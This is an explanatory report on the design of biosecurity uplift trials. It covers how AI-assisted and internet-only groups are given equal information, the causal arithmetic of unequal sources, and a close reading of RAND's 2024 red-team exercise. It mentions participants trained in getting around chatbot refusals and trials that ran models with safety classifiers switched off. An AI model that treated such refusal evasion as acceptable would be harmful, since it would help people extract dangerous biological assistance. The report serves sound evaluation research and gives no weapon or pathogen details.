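# Information parity between AI-assisted and internet-only groups in biosecurity uplift trials

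## What does an uplift trial compare, and what would equal information mean?

A biosecurity uplift trial measures whether access to an AI model makes people better at biological work that somebody could misuse. Researchers give volunteers the same tasks and let some use a chatbot and the internet, while the others use only the internet. The worry is that a model could stand in for the expert a would-be attacker lacks. Companies act on the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran trials of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4, and that the gains it saw on acquiring bioweapons were part of why it put the model in a stricter safety category.

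In this report, uplift is the improvement in a person's performance caused by access to an AI model, compared with what that person would achieve without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, notes that OpenAI has instead used the word for gains from one model version to the next. The word also implies improvement, though access to a model may change nothing or even slow people down.

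### How a trial runs

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site advertised around Boston for adults with at most two weeks of hands-on practice in the relevant laboratory techniques, which was its definition of a novice. Other studies define novices differently. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of the 153 recruits to the AI group, who could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to the control group, who could use the internet but not generative AI.

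Uplift trials assign participants to groups at random because nobody can attempt a task for the first time twice, once with a model and once without. The control group's results are used to estimate how the AI group would have done without the model, which works only if the two groups start out alike. If people chose their own group, the ones already good with computers might all pick the AI.

Random assignment doesn't guarantee equal groups, though, especially when few people or teams are assigned. RAND, an American think tank, compared teams instead of individuals, and only four of its teams worked without a model. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) concluded in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* that a team's membership probably affected its score more than access to AI did. Some comparisons aren't randomized. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, ten of the 57 participants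 alternated between working with AI and without it from one task to the next, which at least allows each person's results with AI to be compared with their own results without it.

The tasks vary widely. RAND's teams spent seven weeks writing plans for fictional attackers. Participants in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) answered written questions in a single session of up to five hours, and Active Site's participants did laboratory work for eight weeks. In any of these tasks, graders should not know who had the model, because a grader who expects the AI to help may give its users higher marks. OpenAI's expert graders marked answers without seeing whether a model had contributed. Active Site's participants submitted laboratory samples under code names, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before anyone measured them.

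Participants are hard to blind because they know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Several of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), all of whom run uplift studies, said that part of any measured effect may therefore come from what users expect AI to do for them.

In the final step, researchers estimate uplift by subtracting the control group's average score from the AI group's. If the AI group averages 6 out of 10 and the control group averages 5, the estimated uplift is one point, with a margin of error that depends on how many people took part and how much their scores varied. Where the outcome is pass or fail, researchers compare the proportions who passed.

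The subtraction attributes every systematic difference between the groups to the AI. If the AI group also had better papers to read, the measured uplift includes the benefit of those papers.

### Why the control group needs the internet

A chatbot's answer about a pathogen can look alarming and still add nothing to what people can find online. One RAND team was encouraged when its model helped it find a dangerous toxin, but Wikipedia and various public health websites discuss the same toxin. Mouton and colleagues found that the troubling outputs mostly mirrored information that was already easy to find online. Researchers can't tell this from a transcript alone, so they need a comparison group that tries the same task with a search engine.

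Two studies from 2023, by Soice and colleagues and by Gopal and colleagues, showed that people could get threat-related biological information from chatbots, but neither had an internet-only group. When OpenAI surveyed the evidence in January 2024, it counted RAND's exercise as the only data point that compared a model with existing resources.

OpenAI designed its trial to measure improvement over existing resources, and was surprised by how much dangerous material was already on the open web. This makes the internet a demanding comparison. Almost any model would appear to help a great deal if the control group had no internet access.

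"The internet, without AI" has also become harder to define, now that search engines show AI-written answers above their results. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use Google's "Web" tab to avoid these answers, and Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool that they knew of on the devices and the network. Control groups vary even more outside biology. Practitioners who spoke to Paskov and colleagues described some that were limited to basic search or non-AI tools, and others that had access to human experts. An uplift figure is always relative to what the control group had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template sentence for reporting results, with a blank for what the AI group was compared with, and "the internet" would be a rather vague entry there.

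### Four things that can be equal or unequal

Information parity means that both groups have access to equivalent outside information, so they differ only in whether they have the AI model. What the model learned in training doesn't count as outside information, because it is part of what the trial is testing. All other information counts. The word "access" tends to lump several different things together.

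A harmless task helps to distinguish them. Suppose the organisers ask two groups of students to plan a routine cell-culture experiment. The students must write down what to buy and when to tend the cells to keep a common laboratory cell line healthy for two weeks.

The first thing to compare is each group's *permitted sources*, meaning what the rules allow it to consult, whether or not anyone finds or reads it. The organisers might give both groups the whole public web, or they might let the AI group log in to a university library while paywalls block the control group. Such rules are easy to write down and easy for an outsider to check.

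*Supplied documents* are papers or expert-selected material that the organisers give to participants or load into the AI system. Suppose they load a good cell-culture handbook into the model. The control students may read it too, since it is on the supplier's website, but they first have to learn that it exists and recognise that it is better than the dozens of blog posts around it. The organisers have done this, the hardest part of the search, for the AI group, even though the rules are the same for everyone. The mismatch can also run the other way. For one task, Zhang and colleagues gave the key paper to the participants in both groups but not to the models.

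The two groups may also differ in their *search tools*. A control student types a query and opens the results one at a time. Some models come with a retrieval tool, software that lets a model search the web or a stored collection and use what it finds in its answer. Such a model could go through dozens of pages on cell culture and return a summary while the control student is still on the second page, even though both can reach the same web. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, includes tools among the choices that can raise the AI group's performance.

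Whether the AI group should have a retrieval tool depends on the estimand, the exact quantity a trial is meant to estimate. To estimate what the model alone contributes, a trial should remove the tool or give the control group something comparable, whereas a trial of the whole product should keep it. OpenAI tested GPT-4 without browsing, while Zhang and colleagues included Gemini Deep Research, a Google system that searches the web and writes up what it finds. The two teams were estimating different quantities, so their figures shouldn't be compared as if they measured the same one.

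The last thing to compare is the *material participants actually read*. Suppose two groups of students have identical rules, with no handouts or retrieval tool. A control student might read a supplier's page and two forum threads, then watch a video on keeping cells free of contamination. A student with the model might ask it for a two-week plan and open only one web page, to check the feeding schedule. Both students were allowed the same sources, but they read almost none of the same material.

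This happens in real trials. In OpenAI's, both experts and students opened fewer web pages per question when they had GPT-4. Some people in the AI group never used the model, and others relied on it entirely and recorded no websites. Active Site's AI group could open every site that the control group could, and it too ran fewer searches. (Both groups nonetheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.)

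A difference in reading between the groups does not by itself break information parity. The organisers fix the permissions, handouts and tools before the trial starts, while the reading happens afterwards and is partly a result of using the model. If a chatbot saves a student three hours of searching, that saving is part of its uplift, and a trial that made everyone read the same pages would remove it.

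Records of what people read can still help to explain their scores. The highest-scoring of RAND's 15 teams had access to a model and knew chatbots very well. Mouton and colleagues examined the chat logs, talked with the team, and attributed its strong biology score mainly to diligent reading of academic papers, though the score alone would have suggested that the AI was responsible.

### Fair to both groups, or true to a real attacker

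People often confuse two comparisons in an uplift trial. Comparing the AI group with the control group shows whether the trial is fair, while comparing both groups with a real attacker shows whether it is realistic.

RAND barred all its teams from using the dark web, printed material and sources in languages other than English. A real attacker would ignore these rules, so they made the exercise somewhat less realistic. But the rules applied to everyone, so they gave neither group a source that the other lacked, though whether they hindered both groups equally is a harder question. OpenAI's five-hour limit was similar, and the company noted that malicious actors would be unlikely to face one.

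A trial can also be realistic but unfair as a test of the model alone. Attackers can use commercial models with built-in search, so it is realistic to give one to the AI group, but the difference in scores then includes the effect of the search tool.

The participants also limit realism. Paskov and colleagues explain that because researchers can't recruit actual bioterrorists, they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, says the notion of uplift is not well defined. Its sample definition starts by specifying the attacker as a low-skilled person acting alone with few resources.

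Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that RAND's study and a second experiment had such extensive limitations that they were more useful for designing future research than as definitive findings. That may well be right, but limitations affect results in different ways. Giving participants fewer papers than a real attacker would have makes a trial less realistic, which limits how far its result applies beyond the trial. The uplift figure itself is undermined if the AI group had papers that the control group lacked, because the comparison between the groups is then unfair.

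Making a trial more realistic can make it harder to control. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that longer studies in more natural settings give participants more chances to swap tips across groups, or to use AI when they shouldn't. Even with AI blocked on the study's devices, four of the 76 people in Active Site's control group admitted to using it occasionally over the eight weeks. Excluding them did not change Hong and colleagues' conclusions.

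Four published trials equipped their groups as follows.

| Trial | Published | Participants | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (Mouton and colleagues) | 2024 | 15 small teams playing attackers, 4 of them without AI | Internet plus one of two chatbots | Internet under the same source rules |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Internet plus GPT-4 without browsing; experts had a version that did not refuse | Internet, no generative AI |
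| Scale AI and SecureBio (Zhang and colleagues) | 2026 | 57 novices | Several models, including Gemini Deep Research; a key paper for one task | Ordinary web search without AI summaries; the same paper for that task |
| Active Site (Hong and colleagues) | 2026 | 153 novices | The control group's websites plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Websites, with forums read-only and AI tools blocked |

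## How do unequal sources change the measured uplift?

A little notation separates the model's contribution from that of better papers.

Y(m,d) is the result a participant would get with model access m and document set d. Model access m is 1 if the participant has the model and 0 if not. The document set d is whatever material the participant has beyond the ordinary web, such as a folder of papers chosen by an expert. Each participant has one possible result for every combination of m and d, but a trial usually reveals only one of these results. E[Y(m,d)] is the average result if everyone in the trial had the same m and d. In a pass-or-fail task, that average is the success rate.

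Take the students with the cell-culture plan again, and suppose that a grader passes or fails each plan. All of them can use the web. Some may also get a model, a folder of well-chosen papers, or both. These success rates are invented:

| | No folder | Folder |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 20% | 35% |
| Model | 40% | 50% |

### Splitting the measured difference

Call the AI group's documents dAI and the control group's documents dC. The trial measures E[Y(1,dAI)] − E[Y(0,dC)]. Now bring in a success rate that the trial never observes, E[Y(1,dC)], which is how people with the model would do if they had only the control group's documents. Subtracting it and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but splits it in two:

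E[Y(1,dAI)] − E[Y(0,dC)] = (E[Y(1,dC)] − E[Y(0,dC)]) + (E[Y(1,dAI)] − E[Y(1,dC)])

The first part is how much better people with the control group's documents do when they also get the model. The second part is the effect of the extra documents on people who already have the model. If both groups have the same documents, the second part is zero and the trial measures only the model's effect.

Suppose the organisers give the folder only to the AI group. 50% of that group passes, compared with 20% of the control group, so the measured uplift is 30 percentage points. The model accounts for 20 of those points, by raising the pass rate from 20% to 40%, and the folder accounts for the other 10, by raising it from 40% to 50%. The measured uplift is therefore 50% higher than what the model alone adds to the ordinary web.

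The folder adds 15 points to the score of a student without the model, but the bias is only 10 points because it depends on how much the folder helps people who have the model. Organisers therefore can't work out the bias by giving the folder to a few volunteers without AI and measuring how much they improve.

Random assignment doesn't remove the problem either, because the organisers' decisions give the groups access to different material. Recruiting a thousand more students would only make the estimate of the 30-point difference more precise. The data don't include the 40% figure that would settle the matter, because nobody in the trial had the model without the folder.

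### Equal documents still allow two answers

In the example, the two ways to restore information parity give different results. If nobody gets the folder, the model raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, a gain of 20 percentage points. If everybody gets it, the model raises the rate from 35% to 50%, a gain of 15 points.

The difference between those gains, 15 − 20 = −5 points, is the interaction between the model and the folder of documents. It is negative because the two partly substitute for each other. Some students who would fail with neither would pass with either one alone, so having both doesn't help them further.

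The interaction could just as well be positive. A novice may get nothing out of a research paper until a model explains it. If 60% of students passed with both aids instead of 50%, the interaction would be +5, and the model would help students with the folder more than students without it. Giving the folder to the AI group alone would then inflate the estimate by 20 points instead of 10. Documents could also help people catch a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues found that the models in Active Site's trial often produced wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. A good reference to check those answers against might help people who relied on them more than people who never saw them, but this is a guess because the trial didn't vary the documents.

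### Ratios move more than points do

Studies often report uplift as the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's. The ratios for the three comparisons in the example are as follows.

| Who gets the folder | AI group | Control group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI group only | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| Nobody | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| Both groups | 50% | 35% | 15 points | 1.43 |

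Part of the fall in the ratio from 2.0 to 1.43 occurs because the folder raises the baseline. Even if the model still added 20 points for students with the folder, taking them from 35% to 55%, the ratio would fall to 1.57.

A low control rate has the opposite effect. If just 2% of the control group passed, the same 20-point gain would give a ratio of 11. Chance also affects the ratio far more when the control rate is low, because a handful of people determine the denominator. In Active Site's trial, 4 of 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, against 5 of 76 in the control group. Hong and colleagues report a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a model that cuts success by three quarters about as well as one that more than doubles it. If two of those five control participants had failed, the ratio would have been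 1.32, but the difference in percentage points would have moved only from −1.4 to +1.2. In the trial's cell-culture task, where the control rate was much higher, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded, a gap of 13.5 points but a ratio of only 1.25.

Zhang and colleagues also report their headline result as a ratio, with novices who had AI 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Taken as a simple ratio of scores, that would be a gain of about 16 percentage points if the controls scored 5%, but about 63 points if they scored 20%. The ratio therefore needs to be reported with the control group's score.

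Some researchers base their threshold for concern on the difference between the groups' scores instead of the ratio. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The researchers counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale. Using the difference avoids the problem of dividing by a small number, but giving the groups unequal documents still changes the result.

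A more dangerous actor can also show a smaller uplift. In the example, students with the folder gain less from the model than students without it, but they reach 50% instead of 40%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues that states and other well-resourced groups may show low relative uplift because they start from a high level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

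### Which way each mismatch pushes

Bias is relative to the quantity being estimated, so the table lists that quantity for each mismatch. The last column uses the invented success rates.

| Mismatch | Quantity wanted | Error | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents for the AI group only | What the model adds to the control group's sources | Too high if the documents help | 30 points instead of 20 |
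| Documents for the control group only | What the model adds when sources are equal | Too low if the documents help | 5 points instead of 15 or 20 |
| Model without browsing, though the product has it | The effect of the whole product | Usually too low | 20 points instead of 30, if browsing would have found the papers |
| Refusals | What the model could do without them | Too low | 15 points instead of 20, if refusals make the model useless to a quarter of the AI group |
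| Tight time limit | The effect for people with time to search | Usually too high | 20 points instead of 15, if the limit stops both groups finding the papers |

Organisers who try to compensate the control group for having no AI can end up giving it better documents than the AI group. If only the control group has the folder, 35% of it passes, compared with 40% of the AI group. The trial would report an uplift of 5 points, too small to trigger an alarm set at ten, although the model adds at least 15 points whether both groups have the folder or neither does.

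If a model's browsing tool is removed, people in the AI group can still use a search engine themselves, so they lose only the model's skill at searching and the time it saves them. The measured uplift is too low only if it is used to estimate the uplift from a product that can browse.

Refusals have a similar effect. Suppose that a model refuses so many requests that a quarter of the AI group gets no benefit from it. Those students pass at 20% and the rest at 40%, which averages 35% and leaves an uplift of 15 points. This understates what the model could do, but it is the correct figure for a product that will be sold with the same safeguards. Active Site used models with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) switched off, so its result is closer to what the models can do than to what an ordinary customer would get. The gap may be small in practice,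 since 89.6% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

A model's refusal rate can change during a trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse far more often after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between the groups stays fair, but the result describes a system that changed partway through. If it reaches only some, people in the same AI group no longer receive the same treatment.

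Time limits are harder to classify because they can lead the groups to use different sources even when the rules are identical. Suppose both groups may use the papers. If the students have a month, they all find the papers, and the model adds 15 points. If they have one afternoon, perhaps none of them finds the papers, and the uplift is 20 points. If the model has a retrieval tool and finds the papers within minutes while the control group runs out of time, the uplift is 30 points. For an attacker with months available, the uplift would be much closer to 15 points.

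A deadline can also hide uplift. In Active Site's trial, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group had reached 21 of the 22 laboratory steps tracked, yet the AI group was no more likely to complete the core sequence. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. If so, the trial's eight weeks were too short to show that uplift. A short deadline probably favours the AI group on tasks that are mostly searching and writing, but the direction of its effect on long practical work is much less certain.

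Several of these mismatches can occur in one trial and partly cancel out. If only the AI group receives a folder of sources, but its model often refuses to answer, the trial could accidentally produce a believable uplift of 20 points.

### When finding the papers is the AI's job

Suppose instead that the organisers provide no folder and the same papers are on the open web. Students without a model never come across them, but a model with a retrieval tool finds them for everyone who uses it. The AI group passes at 50% and the control group at 20%, so the uplift is again 30 points. That figure was inflated when the organisers supplied the papers, but here it fairly measures what the product does for its users, because the product found the papers and would find them for the next customer too.

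An organiser worried about fairness might give both groups printed copies of the papers. The trial would then measure an uplift of 15 points, half of what users gain in practice, so equalising the documents would over-correct. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key paper for one of their tasks and acknowledged that this probably reduced the uplift they could find.

Epidemiologists have debated this problem for decades, since many treatments work partly by changing something else. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) studied how to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) explains the distinction with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or alter how well the drug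 works. To learn how much the drug helps people who take aspirin as they please, researchers need its *total effect*, which includes any effect of the drug through aspirin use. To decide whether doctors should encourage aspirin during treatment, they need the *controlled direct effect*, which is the drug's effect when everyone takes the same fixed amount of aspirin.

In an uplift trial, the model corresponds to the drug and the papers correspond to the aspirin. The total effect compares people who have the model and read whatever it leads them to with people who don't have it and read whatever they find alone. This effect is 30 points in the version where the model does the searching. The controlled direct effect, E[Y(1,d)] − E[Y(0,d)], compares the two groups when both have the same documents d. It is 20 points when neither group has the papers and 15 when both do.

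The difference between uplift measured with unequal sources and uplift measured with equal sources can't always be read as the part that comes from finding papers. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a methods guide, warns that this difference has no clear causal meaning when there is an interaction. In the example, subtracting 20 from 30 suggests that a third of the uplift comes from finding papers, while subtracting 15 suggests half, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

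Robins and Greenland defined a direct effect that does make the parts add up to the total effect. As *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts, their "pure direct effect" holds the intermediate variable at the value it would have had without the treatment. Pearl later renamed it the natural direct effect. In an uplift trial, it is the effect of giving people the model while they read only what they would have read without it. In the example, that effect is 20 points and the papers contribute the other 10, the same split as in the bias formula.

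Some real students in the control group would find the papers and others wouldn't, and nobody can observe what a person in the AI group would have read without the model. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with observing that no experiment on two separate groups can reveal this, however well it randomizes them. Robins and Greenland also showed that testing the same people with and without the exposure isn't enough without special assumptions, so alternating conditions, as ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants did, would not reveal it on its own.

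There is some disagreement about whether the quantity is useful. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* argues that it has no clear policy implications, because no policy could make each person behave as they would have in a different world. Pearl gives the counterexample of a manufacturer that wants to stop its drug from causing headaches and needs to know whether the drug would still work for people whose aspirin habits differ. A developer thinking of removing a retrieval tool is in nearly the same position, but it can test the product without the tool, which is more informative than any calculation.

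Analysts can't correct for unequal sources afterwards by adjusting for what people read. If they compare only the students in each group who opened the key paper, those in the control group are probably better researchers, because they found it unaided, while the model gave it to everyone in the AI group. The comparison would set strong controls against average AI users and make the model look less helpful than it is. Robins and Greenland showed that adjusting for an intermediate variable can produce biased estimates, and ability does seem to matter here. In Active Site's control group, people with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture.

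### Who needs which figure

A developer deciding whether to release a product should want to know the total effect, which is how much better people would do with the product, including its search tools and safeguards, than with what they already have. Any benefit from papers that the product finds is part of that effect. Papers that an expert on the research team chose and loaded into the product should count only if customers will get them too, because otherwise the trial would test a different product from the one that would be released.

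A policymaker asking what the model adds to a library needs the controlled direct effect, which is the model's effect when both groups have the library's documents. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift in a similar way, as the gain over what other publicly available research or tools allow, including the open literature. The policymaker still has to specify the library, because the effect depends on it. In the example, the model adds 20 percentage points for people who have only the ordinary web and 15 for people who already have the best papers. If the policy is to restrict the papers themselves, the relevant figures are the drops from removing them, from 50% to 40% for model users and from 35% to 20% for everyone else.

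One argument for measuring the direct effect is that it is more likely to hold in other settings. Pearl describes a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents some by preventing pregnancies, which themselves cause clots. The pill's total effect depends on how many women would otherwise become pregnant, while its direct effect is a stable biological relationship. The total effect of a model that searches likewise depends on how hard the papers are to find without it. If ordinary search engines improve, the uplift falls even though the model hasn't changed. But the argument is weaker when the documents and the model interact, because the direct effect then depends on the documents too.

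The choice of comparison can change a study's conclusion. Amazon's trial compared people who planned with the model from the start with people who planned with a search engine. It also compared the plans people wrote after a day of their own research with the same people's plans after a second day with the model. Gupta and colleagues report that in at least one of the four weapon domains, the two comparisons gave statistically significant changes in opposite directions. Nobody spent the second day revising without the model, so some of any change between the two days may come from the extra day's work rather than from the model.

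Randomly assigning the model is enough to estimate a product's total effect. To estimate the controlled direct effect from an experiment, Pearl requires researchers to randomize the intermediate variable too, so an uplift trial would also have to randomly assign the documents. Most trials assign only the model. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advise treating any single study as evidence about one specific configuration, and the documents are part of that configuration.

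## What could each group consult in RAND's 2024 red-team exercise?

RAND's exercise is the earliest of the four trials, and its design comes close to information parity. Mouton and colleagues gave every team the same rules about sources and varied only whether the team had a chatbot. Even so, the teams seem to have read very different material.

### Twelve teams and four scenarios

The main comparison involved 12 teams of three researchers. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew chatbots. The teams played attackers in four fictional scenarios: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a chatbot that the report calls LLM A, and a third had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. In total,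 four teams had only the internet and eight also had a chatbot.

Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the team's plan over the seven weeks. A team could therefore work for up to 240 hours, enough time to read many papers.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored each plan separately, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, then submitted final scores. RAND multiplied the biology and security scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score, which penalises lopsided plans. A plan with 5 for one half and 1 for the other gets 2.2, while a plan with 3 for both gets 3.0.

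The report doesn't say whether the experts knew which plans came from AI teams. Two of the eight experts were RAND researchers and two were affiliated with Gryphon Scientific, the research company that helped run the exercise. All the participants came from the same two organisations.

### What the source rules covered

RAND barred the dark web, print and non-English sources, and let the AI teams use their assigned chatbot only through a custom chat interface. Every team received a packet with background on the project and a two-page introduction to AI assistants, including advice on wording requests and dealing with refusals, even though the four internet-only teams had no assistant.

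The report leaves several other sources unmentioned.

| Source | Internet-only teams | AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| English-language web | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dark web, print, other languages | Barred | Barred |
| Introduction to AI assistants | Supplied | Supplied |
| Assigned chatbot | None | LLM A or LLM B |
| Subscription journals | Not stated | Not stated |
| Public chatbots on the web | Not stated | Not stated |
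| Web browsing by the assigned chatbot | Does not apply | Not stated |
| Documents loaded into the assigned chatbot | Does not apply | Not stated |

Journal access matters because the best plan relied heavily on academic papers. Participants may have been able to log in through their employers' libraries, and RAND and Gryphon may not have subscribed to the same journals. If so, some teams could read papers that others couldn't, whether or not they had a chatbot. The report doesn't specify how the two organisations' staff were divided among the teams, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

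The lack of detail about public chatbots is probably less serious. Mouton and colleagues say the internet-only teams had "only internet access", which was presumably meant to exclude chatbots. But by the summer of 2023 anyone could open one in a browser, and the report doesn't describe an explicit ban or any check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in a control group can use commercial AI tools after hours. If anyone on RAND's internet-only teams did, the measured uplift would be too low.

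Readers don't know whether the chatbots could browse, so they can't tell whether the exercise tested a model alone or a model with a retrieval tool. Several AI teams checked their chatbot's answers on the web themselves, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the chatbots couldn't search. RAND also withheld the models' names to avoid implying that any particular one was dangerous, so readers can't look up what each could do. Gupta and colleagues write that the exercise tested GPT-4, but RAND doesn't say so in its report.

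Before RAND had any results, a commenter in an online forum objected to the ban on print. The commenter pointed out that the rule excluded textbooks, but the models had very likely learned from textbooks in training, so an AI team would have a rough substitute for books that the internet-only team couldn't use. Another commenter replied that textbooks are now generally available online, and that RAND hadn't said whether the teams could use paid material.

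Training data don't count as outside information, so the objection doesn't show a breach of information parity. But one rule can still disadvantage the internet-only teams more than the AI teams. That would inflate the measured uplift, so it can't explain why RAND found none.

### The scores

The AI teams averaged 3.30 for viability, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams' 3.52. If the chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan scored in the range that RAND labelled satisfactory.

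| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A did slightly better than the internet-only teams on average, and teams with LLM B did worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. The AI teams scored lower on biology (3.38 against 4.13) and a little higher on operations (3.38 against 3.06), but those differences weren't significant either.

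Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest measured difference that would have been statistically significant, so if the chatbots truly added one point, about half of all exercises this size would not find a significant difference. The team scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.8, so the data are consistent with the chatbots making the plans considerably worse or noticeably better.

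A gain of 0.8 points on RAND's scale would count as material by Amazon's 10% standard, but the exercise would have missed a gain of that size more often than not. The results are decent evidence against a very large uplift from these chatbots, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

With so few teams, one unusual plan can change a group's average a lot. The internet-only team in Scenario 4 was the only one of the 15 teams to dispute its scenario's premise, and it used the first page of its plan to do this. It scored the lowest of the four internet-only teams. Excluding it would raise their average from 3.52 to 3.70, a change almost as large as the measured effect of the chatbots.

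### Refusals sent people back to the web

LLM A refused many detailed questions. According to the chat logs and RAND's discussions with the teams, its users then went back to the internet. One team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". Another said the model saved time but offered nothing that wasn't in the literature, and that a paper would give the team 90 percent of what it needed.

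Mouton and colleagues think this probably explains why teams with LLM A scored about the same as the internet-only teams. For much of the exercise, both groups were doing the same thing. The result is therefore weak evidence of what LLM A knew, and better evidence of how useful the model, with its safeguards, was to someone who also had a search engine.

LLM B answered more readily, but its answers were unreliable and piecemeal. One team said that the longer it worked with the model, the more fact-checking it had to do. Another thought that having to verify the answers might cancel out the benefit. The team with LLM B in Scenario 1 praised its chatbot but got the lowest score of the 12.

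RAND suggests two explanations for LLM B's poor performance. Its users may have accepted wrong answers without doing the reading that would have caught the mistakes, or they may have spent too many of their 240 hours checking answers. RAND says the data can't show which explanation is right. A count of the pages or papers each team opened might have helped, but the report doesn't include one, although RAND kept activity logs as well as chat logs.

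Either explanation would fit a study of consultants that RAND cites. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percent less likely to reach a correct solution. A chatbot can therefore help with some parts of a plan and hinder others, yet produce a null result overall.

### The added team that scored 5.24

When RAND saw that teams were struggling to get useful answers, it added a team whose members were skilled at getting around refusals but lacked either biological or operational experience. This team worked on Scenario 3 with LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest score in the exercise. The original team with the same scenario and LLM had scored 3.24.

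Mouton and colleagues credited this team's biology score mainly to its reading of academic papers. They also found that its skill in dealing with refusals hadn't influenced the result, and that it hadn't relied on the chatbot for the central tactics of its plan. Any internet-only team could have worked the same way, at least if the papers were free to read, so the score is not good evidence that refusals had been hiding the uplift.

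The 5.24 is a bit high. The team started and finished later than the others, so four experts scored its plan instead of eight, and the plan did not go through formal adjudication. Adjudication lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average. Subtracting 0.50 would give the team 4.74, below the 5.11 that a team with LLM A scored in Scenario 2, but still more than a point above the internet-only team in the same scenario.

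RAND also added two teams to Scenario 3 that had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots. The team with LLM A scored 2.12, and the team with LLM B scored 1.25, the lowest of all 15 scores. Having a chatbot didn't make these teams competent planners, but it may still have helped them, since nobody knows how they would have scored without it.

All three added teams had a chatbot, so none has an internet-only counterpart with a similar background. They can't be used to estimate uplift, and RAND left them out of its main comparison. They do show how much teams' scores can differ for other reasons. In Scenario 3, three teams with the same chatbot and source rules scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24.

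The teams also differed in skill, in how much time they had and in how they were scored, so reading alone may not explain that four-point range. In a comment on Lizka (2024), *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, Jeff Kaufman offered two other explanations for the top score, neither of which can be ruled out from one team's logs. People who are good at getting round a chatbot's refusals may also be good at thinking creatively about causing harm, or the result may just be noise from who landed in which team.

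With only four internet-only teams, random assignment couldn't reliably spread diligent readers evenly between the groups. Replacing the internet-only team in Scenario 3 with a team scoring 5.24 would have raised the internet-only average by 0.42 points, nearly twice the difference that RAND measured. The permitted sources were equal, but teams' use of them varied so much that the exercise had little chance of isolating a modest effect of the chatbots.

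### How far the result reaches

Walsh pointed out that with more participants in the exercise, the same difference in scores could have been statistically significant. He also objected that RAND hadn't named its models, which prevents anyone from comparing the result with tests of other systems. Because the exercise tested only planning, he thought a conclusion that chatbots do not increase the risk of an attack overstated its results.

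The last criticism is right about the headline. The report is more careful in places, and says its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But it also concludes that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, which is too confident for a trial whose margin of error includes a gain of 0.8 points. The chat logs support this conclusion better than the scores do, because they contained no critical information that gave the AI teams a meaningful advantage.

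Walsh also noted that reducing plans to numbers hides why they failed. A plan with a serious biological error and one that merely leaves out details can both score 3. RAND proposed splitting its two broad criteria into finer ones for a similar reason. In a study of information parity, finer scores might show whether a team lacked a fact it could have looked up, or had the fact and misused it.

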